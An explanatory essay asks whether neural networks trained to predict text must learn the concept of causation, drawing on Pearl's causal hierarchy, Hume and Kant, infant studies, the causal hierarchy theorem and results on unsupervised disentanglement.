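# Whether trained neural networks are guaranteed to learn concepts such as causation

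## What is being asked, and the ideas it needs

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on very many adjustable numbers. Programmers write the program, but a training procedure uses examples to set the numbers. A network starts out with no fixed concepts, so the concepts it learns depend on its design and its training examples. Researchers disagree about whether training is guaranteed to produce a concept as basic as cause and effect. Philosophers had a similar dispute long before computers, when David Hume and Immanuel Kant gave opposing accounts of where the human mind gets this concept.

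Suppose someone asks a language model (a neural network that produces text) whether a falling barometer causes the storm that follows, and the model correctly outputs "No". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) explains, using an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, that a drop in air pressure both lowers the mercury and brings the storm. But books already contain that answer, and the model could simply be repeating it. Does anything in the network represent one event causing another, as opposed to the two events occurring together?

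Two events "go together", in the sense used here, when one raises the probability of the other. C raises the probability of E when P(E | C), the probability of E given C, is higher than P(E | not C). A low barometer reading raises the probability of a storm in this sense, and a storm raises the probability of a low reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that probability-raising is always symmetric, so it alone cannot show which of two events is the cause, or whether some third thing causes both.

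### Weights, activations and next-token training

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights. To process a piece of text, the program cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The first layer combines these lists with some of the weights to produce new lists, and each later layer does the same with the previous layer's results. The intermediate lists are the activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write this as a recursion in which each layer's activations are a function of the previous layer's activations, and the weights determine that function. After training, the weights stay the same for every input, while the activations differ from input to input.

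The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and training uses these probabilities to adjust the weights. Suppose the text reads "the barometer fell, and then came the storm", and a half-trained network that has seen the words before "storm" gives it a probability of 0.02. The training procedure computes a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right token, here about 3.9. It then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the penalty, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. If "storm" later gets a probability of 0.5, the penalty falls to about 0.7. Developers of chat systems add further rounds of training on instructions and graded answers, which also change the weights.

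The penalty has no term for causes. It falls by the same amount whether the weights encode something like a model of the atmosphere or only a record that two words often appear together.

The same process produces the "No" about the barometer. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) put yes-or-no causal questions to language models with frozen weights and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. Researchers can look for a concept in these output probabilities or in the activations, for which they have two main tools. A probe is a small classifier that they train to read a property, such as the direction of a causal link, from the activations. In an activation edit, they change some of the activations in the middle of a run to see what happens to the output.

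A network's answer can disagree with what a probe finds in its activations. One of Ding and Zhang's prompts describes an imaginary world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. Asked about that world, Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, answered "No", which fits common sense, while a probe on the same activations returned "Yes", which fits the prompt. So a wrong answer does not show that the network lacks the relevant information. The probe does not show that the network uses that information either, since according to Joshi and colleagues, a successful probe supports only the claim that a property can be decoded from a layer.

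### A causal fact, a causal model, and the concept of causation

The sentence "the network has captured causation" is ambiguous, and much of the argument about it comes from people reading it differently.

On the weakest reading, the network stores a causal fact, meaning a single claim such as "smoking causes cancer". *Can Foundation Models Talk Causality?* (2022) describes how a language model can learn such a claim from word statistics alone. Altitude affects temperature, so people write about altitude causing temperature, and the phrases for the two appear together. The network learns a correlation between descriptions that happen to be about a cause. *Causal Parrots* (2023) calls this a "correlation of causal facts". The stored claim may still be true and useful.

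A causal model of one domain represents what affects what. For example, air pressure affects both the barometer and the storm, but the barometer affects neither. With this model, one can answer questions that nobody has written down, such as whether sealing the barometer in a pressurised box will keep the storm away. A stored sentence about barometers and storms may not help answer this, but the model shows that the box won't prevent the storm, because the barometer doesn't affect it.

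Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, report good evidence of such a map in a small network. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on strings in an invented language describing artificial systems of four variables each. For 1,000 of the systems, the training text included data but no worked answers to what-would-have-happened questions. The network's answers to such questions were still almost exactly right. When the researchers edited its activations to change one link in a represented system, its output changed to the answer that the altered system implies. All the systems were of one narrow mathematical kind, and the result gives no reason to expect the network to have a map of anything the strings left out, such as the weather.

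On the strongest reading, the network must learn a general concept of causation that applies in any domain, including those not in its training data. A network with a thousand separate domain maps that had no common part would lack this concept. Testing for it requires subject matter that the training text cannot have covered. Ding and Zhang include questions of roughly this sort as a control, replacing smoking and cancer with placeholder words that have no real-world content.

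Evidence that a network knows a causal fact is therefore not evidence that it has a causal model, and evidence that it has a causal model is not evidence that it has the concept of causation. Likewise, a wrong answer about barometers would not show that the concept is missing, because a person can understand what causing is without knowing any meteorology.

### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

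Researchers mostly use a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to describe what a causal model adds to a record of correlations. In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie ask which questions a reasoner can answer, rather than what causality is. They identify three levels, which they call seeing, doing and imagining.

The scheme rests on structural causal models. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define one by four ingredients: background variables that factors outside the model determine, the variables that the model is meant to explain, a function for each of these that produces its value from its direct causes and the background, and a probability distribution over the background. For the barometer, let A = 1 mean that air pressure has dropped, B = 1 that the barometer reads low, and S = 1 that a storm comes.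 With u, v and w as independent background variables, each 0 or 1, the model is:

- A = u
- B = A, or the opposite of A if v = 1 (a faulty reading)
- S = A, or the opposite of A if w = 1 (an unusual day)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives an example with the same causal structure, in which a potassium deficiency makes a woman both eat bananas and suffer migraines. If we use its numbers here, pressure drops on 20% of days, and v and w each equal 1 on 10% of days.

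The first level, seeing, covers questions such as how likely a storm is when the barometer reads low. The barometer reads low on 26% of days, and on 17% of all days it reads low and a storm comes, so P(S = 1 | B = 1) is 0.17/0.26, or about 0.65. When the reading is high, the probability of a storm is about 0.12, so the reading helps forecast storms.

The second is doing, as when someone pushes the needle down by hand. Pearl writes this as do(B = 1), which means replacing the equation for B with B = 1 and leaving the other equations unchanged. The equation for S does not contain B, so P(S = 1 | do(B = 1)) and P(S = 1 | do(B = 0)) are both 0.26, the overall frequency of storms. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) gives the same result for a version with only two variables, where intervening on the barometer does not change the probabilities of the weather. Intervening on the pressure does change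 the probability of a storm, since P(S = 1 | do(A = 1)) is 0.9.

Forcing a barometer's reading also makes it useless as a sign of pressure. In *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (2020), for example, a dog can press a button that sets the barometer high whatever the pressure. A learner that knows only the correlation between the reading and the pressure will go wrong as soon as it acts on that correlation.

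None of this matters for pure forecasting. *Causality in Bayesian Belief Networks* (2013) illustrates this with the same two variables. Given either the weather or the barometer reading, one can predict the other very well without knowing which way the causation runs. The direction matters only when something outside the system changes one of them. This is why a network trained only to predict is a hard case.

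Seeing and doing can even give opposite results. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a population in which 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if a health official gave the drug to everyone, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if no one got it. This happens because doctors prescribe the drug mostly to patients with a certain symptom, which only people with a natural resistance to the disease show. The drug helps resistant patients and kills the others, who seldom take it.

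Questions at the third level, imagining, concern a particular case that has already happened. Suppose the barometer read low yesterday and a storm came. Would the storm have come if someone had held the needle up? The probability that it would have is P(S_{B=0} = 1 | B = 1, S = 1), where the subscript marks the imagined setting. To compute it, we use yesterday's facts to infer what we can about the background variables, replace the equation for B with B = 0, and compute S again with the same background. S is still 1, so the probability is 1. The answer to the corresponding question about doing was 0.26 because it was about all days, not only those like yesterday.

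Answers to questions at this level depend on the equations themselves. If the pressure dropped yesterday and a storm came, would the storm have come had the pressure stayed steady? Under the equations above, the answer is no, because a storm on a day of falling pressure means w = 0, and with w = 0 steady pressure brings no storm. A different equation for S could make one day in ten stormy whatever the pressure, eight in ten stormy only if the pressure drops, and one in ten calm regardless. Every probability of seeing and of doing would stay the same, but the probability that yesterday's storm would have come anyway would be one in nine. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) accordingly requires a structural causal model at the third level, whereas a diagram of arrows with probabilities attached is enough for the second.

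The levels also apply to the inside of a network. Joshi and colleagues place probes on the level of seeing, because a probe detects an association between activations and some property, and they place activation edits on the level of doing. They hold that evidence from one level does not justify a claim on the next.

### Guaranteed, likely, and found in this model

Claims that networks learn causation also differ in strength. A guarantee covers every network that meets stated conditions, for instance on the data and on how low the penalty has fallen. It needs a proof, and a single network that meets the conditions but lacks the concept would refute it.

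Guarantees of this kind depend heavily on their conditions. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the data and the assumptions together leave only one possible value for it, sometimes up to a harmless relabelling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when two variables are linearly related, their joint probabilities can't show which is the cause if the noise is bell-shaped, but can if the noise has some other shape and there is no hidden common cause. The guarantee therefore depends on the shape of the noise, which the people who collect the data may never have checked. It also covers only what the data determine, not whether a given network's training extracts it.

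Saying the concept is likely means that most networks trained in a certain way will have it. Support for this can come from measuring many networks, or from an argument about inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some solutions to others that fit the data equally well. Ding and Zhang found their gap between probe and answer in models from three developers and across a wide range of sizes. This is some evidence of a regularity, though three developers are not many.

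Butkus and Kriegeskorte's result is of the "found in this model" kind, a claim about one set of weights. In 2017, Pearl and Mackenzie placed the learning machines of the day on the level of seeing, and argued that a system with only observational data and no causal model would never answer questions about interventions. Butkus and Kriegeskorte accept the theory behind this but object that data a network receives passively need not be purely observational. Ordinary text is full of interventions, as when Alice eats the cake to find out whether she will grow. Their own training strings also described interventions, so the experiment does not refute Pearl and Mackenzie's conditional argument. One network is enough to undermine the broader claim that training on prediction can never yield a causal model, but showing that such training always does would take far more.

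## Built-in and learned categories: the argument from Hume and Kant

### Hume on where the idea of cause comes from

In *Of the Idea of Necessary Connexion*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume begins with the rule that every idea is a copy of an earlier impression, meaning something a person has sensed or felt. So to find out what we mean when we think that a cause makes its effect happen, he says, we should look for the impression that this idea copies.

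Hume looks first at the outside world. When one billiard ball strikes another and the second moves, an observer sees one motion and then the other, but nothing that joins them. He adds that if the joining force were visible, people could predict an effect the first time they met its cause, which they can't do.

Hume then considers the power we seem to feel when we decide to move an arm. A man whose arm has just become paralysed tries to move it and feels as much in command of it as a healthy man does, so the feeling can't be a perception of a real power. The will also moves the arm only through muscles and nerves, which most people know nothing about. Hume argues that the same is true when we call up a thought. We notice a decision and then an idea, but not how the decision produces the idea.

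The hundredth collision looks just like the first, so repetition adds nothing to what the observer sees. After enough collisions, though, he feels compelled to expect the second ball to move as soon as the first one reaches it. Hume concludes that the idea of a necessary connection is a copy of this feeling, since the events themselves "seem conjoined, but never connected".

Hume ends with two definitions of a cause. The first is an object followed by another, where all objects like the first are followed by objects like the second. He adds, "in other words", that if the first object had not existed, the second never would have. The second definition is an object followed by another, where the appearance of the first always brings the other to mind.

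Hume's definition about similar objects differs in meaning from the phrase he adds to it. Suppose barometers never failed and every drop in pressure brought a storm. A storm would then follow every low reading, so the low reading would count as the cause of the storm under the definition. Yet the storm would have come without the barometer. In Pearl's terms, the definition belongs to the level of seeing and the added phrase to the level of imagining. A learner could therefore apply the definition correctly and still wrongly conclude that low barometer readings cause storms.

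Hume's argument about the will also bears on the common view that a neural network needs a body to get the idea of causation. If he is right, having a body supplies no impression of power, but it may supply better data. Someone who pushes a barometer's needle down on many calm days and sees no more storms than usual has evidence that moving the needle doesn't cause storms. He might never have got that evidence by only watching barometers, and it doesn't depend on what he felt while pushing.

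### Kant's reply

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Causality* (2008), Immanuel Kant agreed with Hume that we don't perceive necessary connections through the senses and that the mind contributes them. In 1766 Kant still held that we can learn about causes only from experience. By the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he thought habit was the wrong kind of source for the concept of causation.

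Kant's reason was that we can learn from experience only that a rule has had no exceptions so far, which he calls comparative universality. When we say that one thing causes another, we mean that the effect has to follow, with no exceptions possible. He calls this strict universality, and no number of observations can establish it. If Hume's account were true, Kant argues, we would feel compelled to expect the effect, but we would have lost the concept of cause.

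Kant gives an example in the *Prolegomena* (1783). Someone notices that a stone gets warm whenever the sun has shone on it for long enough. This only describes what they have perceived. If they then say that the sun warms the stone, they are claiming something that should hold for everybody and at all times. Looking at more stones would not give them this extra content. They get it by applying what Kant calls a category, a concept they did not take from experience.

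Kant argues that we need the category of cause to experience events. His argument is in the Second Analogy, the part of the *Critique* that defends the principle that every change has a cause. When we look over a house, we can start at the roof or at the ground, and we don't conclude that the roof existed before the ground floor. When we watch a ship drift downstream, we have to see it upstream first. Our perceptions come one after another in both cases, so we can't tell from their succession alone that something has happened. Kant holds that we perceive the ship's movement as an event because we take the order of our perceptions to follow a rule, under which the later state had to come after the earlier one. A mind without the concept of cause would have a stream of perceptions but no experience of anything happening, so it could not learn the concept by watching events.

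Many philosophers doubt that Kant's argument works. P. F. Strawson objected in *The Bounds of Sense* (1966) that Kant moves between two kinds of necessity. If the ship is in fact moving downstream, we must see it upstream first, but it doesn't follow that the ship had to move downstream.

Scholars also disagree about how much Kant was trying to prove. The Kant scholar Lewis White Beck distinguished "every event has some cause" from "the same cause always has the same effect", as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Kant and Hume on Causality*. Beck thought that the Second Analogy defends only the first claim. Vatansever (2018) contrasts a modest reading, on which Kant answers Hume only about causation, with a strong one, on which he also tries to solve the problem of induction (what entitles us to expect the future to be like the past). The Stanford Encyclopedia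 of Philosophy takes the stronger view and argues that Kant thought particular causal laws were necessary too.

On both readings, though, people have to learn from experience which particular laws hold. A mind with Kant's category would know that the storm has a cause, but would still have to investigate whether the cause was the barometer or the air pressure. So the category corresponds to the general concept of causation and does not include a causal model of the weather or anything else.

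### The argument carried over to networks

*Seeing like a human*, an essay on the Substack blog Humble Knowledge, applies this dispute to AI. It describes the training of generative AI as Humean, because developers supply a great deal of data and let the system derive everything from it. Humans, by contrast, have certain concepts "hardwired" into the way they experience the world, and so don't have to learn them. The essay suggests that this is one reason why AI systems need so much more data than people do. Applied to causation, the argument is:

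1. A network learns everything it has from its training data.
2. The training data do not contain the category of cause and effect.
3. So nothing ensures that a trained network has the category.

Hume and Kant would both have accepted something like the claim about data, since both thought that we cannot perceive necessary connection.

The essay's main example is space. People blind from birth describe rooms with corners and corridors with length, and the essay takes this to show that humans have a built-in spatial structure, which it mistakenly includes in Kant's list of categories. Kant's twelve categories are all concepts, including cause and effect. He classed space and time as forms of intuition, which are ways we perceive particular things rather than concepts we apply to them. Even if people born blind have an innate sense of space, we can't infer anything about causation from it.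 They may also have learned about space by touching things and walking around.

The argument also has a logical problem. If the two premises were literally true, no network could have the category, which is a much stronger conclusion than that nothing ensures it. To reach the weaker conclusion, one has to allow that a network might get the category in some other way, and then show that no such way is reliable.

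### What a network has before training

Some of a neural network's structure is built in rather than learned from data. In *Hume's Externalist Gambit*, Clatterbuck (2023) compares deep neural networks with Hume's theory of the mind, in which experience builds up associations between ideas. She points out that even this theory needs some innate structure, because the mind must already have the principles of association. Hume called habit a principle of human nature.

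Networks likewise have inductive biases that come from their design. A layer with fewer units than the one before it forces the network to compress what it has received. In the usual text-generating models, each position can draw only on the words before it. Word order can differ from the order of events, as in "the street was wet because it had rained", where the effect comes first, so this restriction isn't a built-in sense that causes come before effects.

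One could repair the premise by saying that nothing in a standard network's design favours causes over other things that help with prediction. This seems right for current language models, judging by their published designs. In *Words as Difference Makers*, Pietsch (2026) notes that developers' choices, such as the number of layers, build in no assumptions about language itself. These choices also build in no assumptions about subjects such as the weather.

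The contrast with hardwired humans is also doubtful as an account of Kant. He was asking what experience requires, and did not claim that people are born with a stock of information. The computer scientist Richard Evans, in a chapter of Kim and Schönecker's *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reads Kant as asking what any physical system would have to do to have experience. If this is right, Kant's argument doesn't depend on how a system acquired the category, so the fact that a network started with random weights doesn't settle whether it has it. A network that had experience in Kant's sense, of lasting objects whose properties change over time, would have to be using the category, even if it had acquired it in training. If a network has no such experience, nothing about what it has learned follows from Kant's argument.

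### Whether data can supply the concept

Hume was thinking of an observer watching billiard balls. A language model trains on text written by people who have a concept of causation, and that text is full of words like "because" and "prevents". Clatterbuck shows that Hume himself gave language a large role in abstract thought. We only ever see particular triangles, but hearing the word "triangle" with many different ones leads us to link them and notice the features they share. Clatterbuck calls this the "externalist gambit", since the structure comes from language outside the mind.

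The word "cause" could do something similar for collisions, infections and price rises. Hume would say that a network that had learned these links and used them to predict effects was missing nothing, because he thought there was no further idea of connection. Kant would say it was missing necessity. A more practical test for prediction and action is whether the network can distinguish causes from things that merely occur alongside them. Having the word "cause" doesn't guarantee this, because people also misuse it.

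Humans might offer evidence about whether the concept of causation can be learned. Leslie and Keeble (1987), in *Do Six-Month-Old Infants Perceive Causality?*, showed infants a film in which one brick hits another and the second moves off at once. When the infants lost interest, the researchers played the film backwards. Other infants saw a version with a short pause between the contact and the second brick's movement, followed by its reversal. Reversing the film changes the direction of movement equally in both versions, but it changes which brick seems to push the other only in the version without a pause. The infants who saw that version regained more interest after the reversal, which Leslie and Keeble took as evidence that these infants had perceived the push.

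In later work, Cohen and Amsel (1998) also found a response to causality at about six months, but younger infants seemed to respond to simpler features, such as whether the movement was continuous. This suggests that the ability develops over the first months. But Mascalzoni and colleagues (2013) reported that newborns prefer to look at a collision without a pause. Experience of collisions is unlikely to explain this preference, though a liking for some visual feature of the display might. The experiments also concern only one kind of physical contact, and an infant who sees one brick push another may have no general concept that also covers medicines and diseases. The psychologist Alison Gopnik distinguishes research that stresses mechanism from research that stresses agency, association or probability, and films of bricks mostly concern mechanism.

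Even if infants had a general concept of causation very early, it would not have to be innate. Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2011) tested this in *Learning a Theory of Causality* with a computer model of an ideal learner. The learner received data on which events occurred together in several separate systems. It had to work out what caused what in each system and, at the same time, find a general theory of how causes behave in all of them. It used Bayesian inference, starting with a probability for each candidate theory and revising these probabilities as the data came in.

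The learner often found the correct general theory before it had worked out the particular systems, which Goodman and colleagues call the "blessing of abstraction". It could use evidence from all the systems to infer the general theory, but only evidence from a given system to infer that system's causes. The learner did almost as well as one that had the correct theory from the start. An early grasp of causation is therefore weaker evidence that the concept is innate than it seems.

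But the researchers built in quite a lot. They gave the learner a powerful method of inference and a logical language that could express both the correct theory and its rivals. In some runs they added "perceptual input analyzers", simple detectors that label certain kinds of event and make the theory easier to find. They conclude that it may be most efficient to build in a strong learning mechanism and perceptual aids, without an abstract notion of causality.

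This is good evidence against the claim that a learner must have the category before it can learn about causes, but much weaker evidence about neural networks. The ideal learner chose among theories that included the right one, whereas a network adjusts its weights a little at a time and has no list of theories to choose from. Goodman and colleagues also say that their results are purely computational, so the results don't show that children learn this way.

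### Causes among words and causes in the world

Pietsch argues that training a language model on varied text works like the experimental method of changing one thing at a time. To find out which switch controls a ceiling light, for example, you flip one switch, leave the others alone and see whether the light changes. If it does, that switch is a difference-maker, a circumstance that changes the outcome.

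For a language model, the circumstances are the words so far and the outcome is the next word. Suppose separate sentences in the training text say that the English word "dog" translates to the German "Hund", that the English word "dog" translates to the French "chien", and that the English word "cat" translates to the German "Katze". A network that ignores either the animal or the language will get some of these wrong and receive a higher penalty. If another sentence has "token" in place of "word" and still ends in "Hund", a network that treats this change as important will also do worse. Lowering the penalty therefore pushes the network to rely on the words that affect which word comes next.

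Pietsch extends this to accidental correlations. Rain makes a street wet, and people in raincoats are present in 95% of the cases where the street is wet. He argues that a network that could use either the rain or the raincoats should learn to ignore the raincoats, because relying on them even slightly would lead to mistakes.

That is right when the text mentions the rain. To see what happens otherwise, it helps to work out what the penalty rewards. Suppose that after a certain kind of passage, a word comes next in a fraction y of N cases, and the network gives it probability x. The total penalty is

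−N[y ln x + (1 − y) ln(1 − x)].

Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives y/x = (1 − y)/(1 − x), which holds only when x = y. The network does best when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

In the barometer example, assuming for simplicity that the text reports each day accurately, the earlier numbers show when the reading matters. If a passage states that the pressure has dropped, the best probability to assign to a storm is 0.9 whatever the barometer reads, as Pietsch would expect. If the passage mentions only a low reading, the best probability is 0.65, compared with about 0.12 for a high one. A network that ignored the barometer would have to use 0.26 in both cases and would incur a larger penalty on average. Training therefore favors relying on a non-cause whenever the text leaves out the real cause.

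Pietsch's method yields necessary relationships only if nothing relevant varies unnoticed in the background, and he thinks the text so far is usually enough to meet this condition. That may be true for predicting words, since a network can predict well from signs and symptoms. But it is much less plausible for finding causes, because writers constantly leave causes out.

A further problem is that dependence between words can run in the opposite direction to causation in the world. If a story mentions a wet street, the next sentence is more likely to be about rain. The phrase "wet street" is then a difference-maker for the word "rain", but wet streets don't cause rain. Even the dependence between the words need not be causal, because the writer may have chosen both with a rainy day in mind.

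Pietsch says the necessity his method detects may be causal or definitional. For example, "dog" and "German" lead to "Hund" because of what the words mean. He also grants that training may not find the best solution, that two words which always occur together can't be told apart, and that what a network learns about text represents the world only if developers have chosen the text well. With these qualifications, his argument is a good reason to expect networks to do more than memorise common phrases, but it does not show that the difference-makers they find are causes in the world. Whether training on prediction could force a network to find such causes is partly a mathematical question, since different causal models can produce the same data.

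### Building the category in

Evans took the opposite approach and wrote Kant's requirements into a program called the Apperception Engine. It receives a sequence of sensor readings and searches for a set of explicit rules that would produce them. The rules must describe lasting objects whose properties change according to general laws, and they must satisfy conditions Evans takes from Kant on how the parts of an experience fit together. Some of the rules are causal, stating that if certain things hold now, something else will hold at the next step. The form of a causal law is therefore built into the program before it receives any data, and the program only has to learn which particular laws fit the data.

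In *Making Sense of Sensory Input* (2021), Evans and colleagues tested the program on cellular automata (rows of cells that change by fixed rules), rhythms and simple tunes, number and letter sequences from intelligence tests, and tasks in which objects pass out of sight. The program had to predict later readings and fill in missing ones, and it did considerably better than the neural networks they compared it with. Evans attributes its ability to learn from very little data to the Kantian conditions, which exclude most possible explanations. People can read the rules it produces to check what it has learned, which is very hard to do with a language model's weights.

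These problems, however, were small and tidy. In his chapter in Kim and Schönecker, Evans says that logic-based learning systems generally struggle with noisy data and are hard to apply to large datasets, whereas neural networks handle both well. He hopes to combine the two approaches. Nobody has shown that a program like this can learn from text close to the amount and variety that language models use.

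It's also not clear that Evans built in the concept that matters here. A rule about what comes next is close to Hume's definition of a cause as something that similar effects always follow. If the data showed a storm just after every low barometer reading but didn't include air pressure itself, the program could adopt the rule that low readings bring storms. That rule would have the form of a causal law and fit all the data, but it would be false.

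*Seeing like a human* assumes that built-in structures help because they match the world. Some probably do, but this needs separate evidence. Evans notes that experience in Kant's sense can misrepresent the world, so showing that we must think in terms of causes would not show that we have identified any particular cause correctly. For example, adults who watch the films of the bricks also see one brick push the other, and can't help it, although nothing on the screen is pushing anything.

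## What learning to predict does and does not force a network to learn

### Two causal models with the same training loss

Suppose a network trains on records of two events, X and Y, each of which either happens (1) or doesn't (0). X happens half the time. Y happens in 80% of the cases where X does, and in 20% of the cases where X doesn't. These numbers fix how often each combination occurs:

| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
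|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| X = 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

At least two causal models produce this table. In one, a fair coin sets X, and Y copies X except in 20% of cases, when it takes the opposite value. In the other, a fair coin sets Y, and X copies Y with the same error rate.

The training penalty depends only on the table. If each record gives X first and then Y, the lowest average penalty a network can reach is 0.69 for X, which it can only guess, plus 0.50 for Y. The total of 1.19 is the same for both causal models, and would be the same if the records gave Y first. More data would improve the network's estimate of the table but would not show which model generated the data, because both models produce the same table.

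The models predict different results when someone sets X from outside. If X causes Y, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.8. If Y causes X, setting X does not affect Y, so the probability stays at 0.5. It is also 0.5 in a third model that fits the table, where X and Y each copy a hidden coin flip with an error rate of about 11%. The barometer and the storm are related in this way, with air pressure as the hidden coin.

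The table does rule out some answers, because P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) lies between 0.4 and 0.9 in every causal model that fits it. X is already 1 in half of all cases, and Y is 1 in four-fifths of those, which contributes 0.4. The table doesn't show how the other half would turn out if someone set X to 1, so they could contribute anything from 0 to 0.5.

A network might still learn the right model because its inductive bias happens to favour it. But if the other model were true and produced the same data, the same bias would favour the wrong one. No training procedure that receives only these records can be reliable in both cases, so lowering the penalty can't guarantee the right model.

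Passive data can sometimes reveal the direction of causation when it includes more variables. In the barometer model, a drop in pressure and a fault in the instrument are independent of each other. Among days with a low reading, though, they are perfectly dependent, because exactly one of them must have happened. Inferring a causal direction from this pattern requires assuming that there are no hidden common causes and no influences that happen to cancel out. Under both assumptions, the pattern can arise only if pressure and fault both affect the reading.

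### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost every structural causal model, the three levels of seeing, doing and imagining do not collapse. They call this the causal hierarchy theorem. A higher level "collapses" into a lower one if every model that agrees with the true model about the lower level also agrees with it about the higher one. If doing collapsed into seeing, anyone with enough observations could work out the effect of every intervention from any model that fits them.

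"Almost every" is a technical term here, meaning that the exceptions have measure zero. A model drawn at random from any smooth probability distribution over models has probability zero of being an exception, just as a random number between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being exactly one half. Exceptions are still possible, and the models that occur in nature may not be drawn at random.

The qualification matters only for the step from doing to imagining, because the proof for the step from seeing to doing covers every model. If some variables in the true model affect others, a rival model can produce the same observed frequencies by removing all those links and letting one hidden variable set everything at once. If no variable affects another, a rival can add a link that doesn't change the observed frequencies.

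Bareinboim and colleagues give an example of such an invisible link. In the true model, one coin determines whether a patient gets a treatment and another determines whether the patient recovers, so the treatment does nothing. In the rival model, patients get the treatment if the two coins match, and they recover if the first coin is heads. The treatment would also cure patients whose first coin is tails and second is heads, but they never get it because their coins don't match. In both models, half the patients recover, and treatment and recovery are uncorrelated. But giving everyone the treatment would leave the recovery rate at 50% in the true model and raise it to 75% in the rival. So a network could learn from perfect data that two things are uncorrelated and still be wrong about whether one affects the other.

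The theorem allows any structural causal model as an alternative, including those with hidden common causes. Assumptions that rule out some of these models can make it possible to infer causation from observations. Ibeling and Icard (2021) compare several cases in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*. The guarantee for linear relationships with noise that isn't bell-shaped extends from two variables to whole models, again provided that there are no hidden common causes. If hidden common causes are possible, observations alone never determine the model without further restrictions.

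Ibeling and Icard prove that some of these assumptions can't be checked against data. No amount of experimental data could verify an assumption that would generally let us work out answers about imagining from experiments. Roughly, data can verify a claim only if the claim also holds for all sufficiently similar probabilities, and the models in which the levels collapse always have very similar models in which they don't. The result still holds when the order of the variables in time is known. If Y comes after X, Y can't cause X, but the two could still share a hidden cause, as a barometer's fall and the storm that follows it do.

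A network with causal structure built in can still get interventions wrong. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) studies structural causal models whose equations are neural networks. For almost any true model, there is a network of this kind that matches the observations perfectly but gives different results under intervention. The paper's remedy is to supply the causal diagram, meaning the arrows without the equations, and require the network to be consistent with it. Under some conditions the network then gets interventions right, but much of the causal knowledge comes from whoever supplied the diagram.

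Recent papers extend the point to other settings. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs examples for decision processes, in which someone chooses an action at each step and the state of the system changes. Two processes can look identical to a passive observer even though their actions have different effects. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) takes finite models without randomness that agree on a recorded history, and measures how far one must depart from that history to tell them apart.

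### Recovering the variables themselves

The data in these examples are already divided into variables. A network that trains on images or raw text also has to learn the variables, and it can't represent air pressure as a cause of storms unless something inside it stands for air pressure. Researchers who study "disentanglement" assume that a few independent factors, such as an object's position and colour, generate each image. They look for a representation in which each factor has its own coordinate.

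Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabelled data alone can't guarantee that a network learns the separate factors that generated the data. Two or more independent factors can be mixed in infinitely many ways into new factors that have exactly the same joint distribution but each depend on every old one. With a suitably adjusted generating process, the new factors produce the same images equally often. So a method that perfectly separates one set of factors fails to separate the other, and the images alone aren't enough to tell which set is real.

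The bell curve gives the simplest case. Let z₁ be a disc's position and z₂ its colour, each with a standard bell-curve distribution. Their joint density depends only on z₁² + z₂², so it looks like a round hill. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, b = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

Since a² + b² = z₁² + z₂², the hill has the same shape along the new axes, and a and b are also independent with standard bell-curve distributions. A network that turns z₁ and z₂ into images can use a and b instead if its first layer rotates them back, as *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) explains. But moving the disc by one unit changes both a and b by about 0.7, so neither is the position or the colour.

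This can also happen without a round hill. In *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning*, Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2022) give an example with two factors spread evenly over a square. They rotate the points inside a disc at the centre of the square, by an angle that changes with distance from the centre and shrinks to zero at the disc's edge. Points outside the disc stay where they are. The rotation thoroughly mixes the two factors, but the points still cover the square evenly. Ghosh and colleagues used this example to refute a published theorem that claimed to guarantee separate factors when each can vary over its full range whatever the others do. The theorem was then revised to include another assumption.

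The impossibility result concerns arbitrary data, so a network's biases might still suit real images. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods meant to separate factors and 50 random starting points for each setting. According to their follow-up, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in results. A lucky run with poor settings could beat an unlucky run with the best ones, and the researchers found no way to tell good runs from bad without labels.

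A mixed representation still contains all the information, and a probe could read the disc's position by adding a and b. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, also found that better separation didn't necessarily reduce the amount of data needed for later tasks. The theorem therefore shows that we can't assume a network's own coordinates match the variables of a causal model, not that networks lack concepts such as position.

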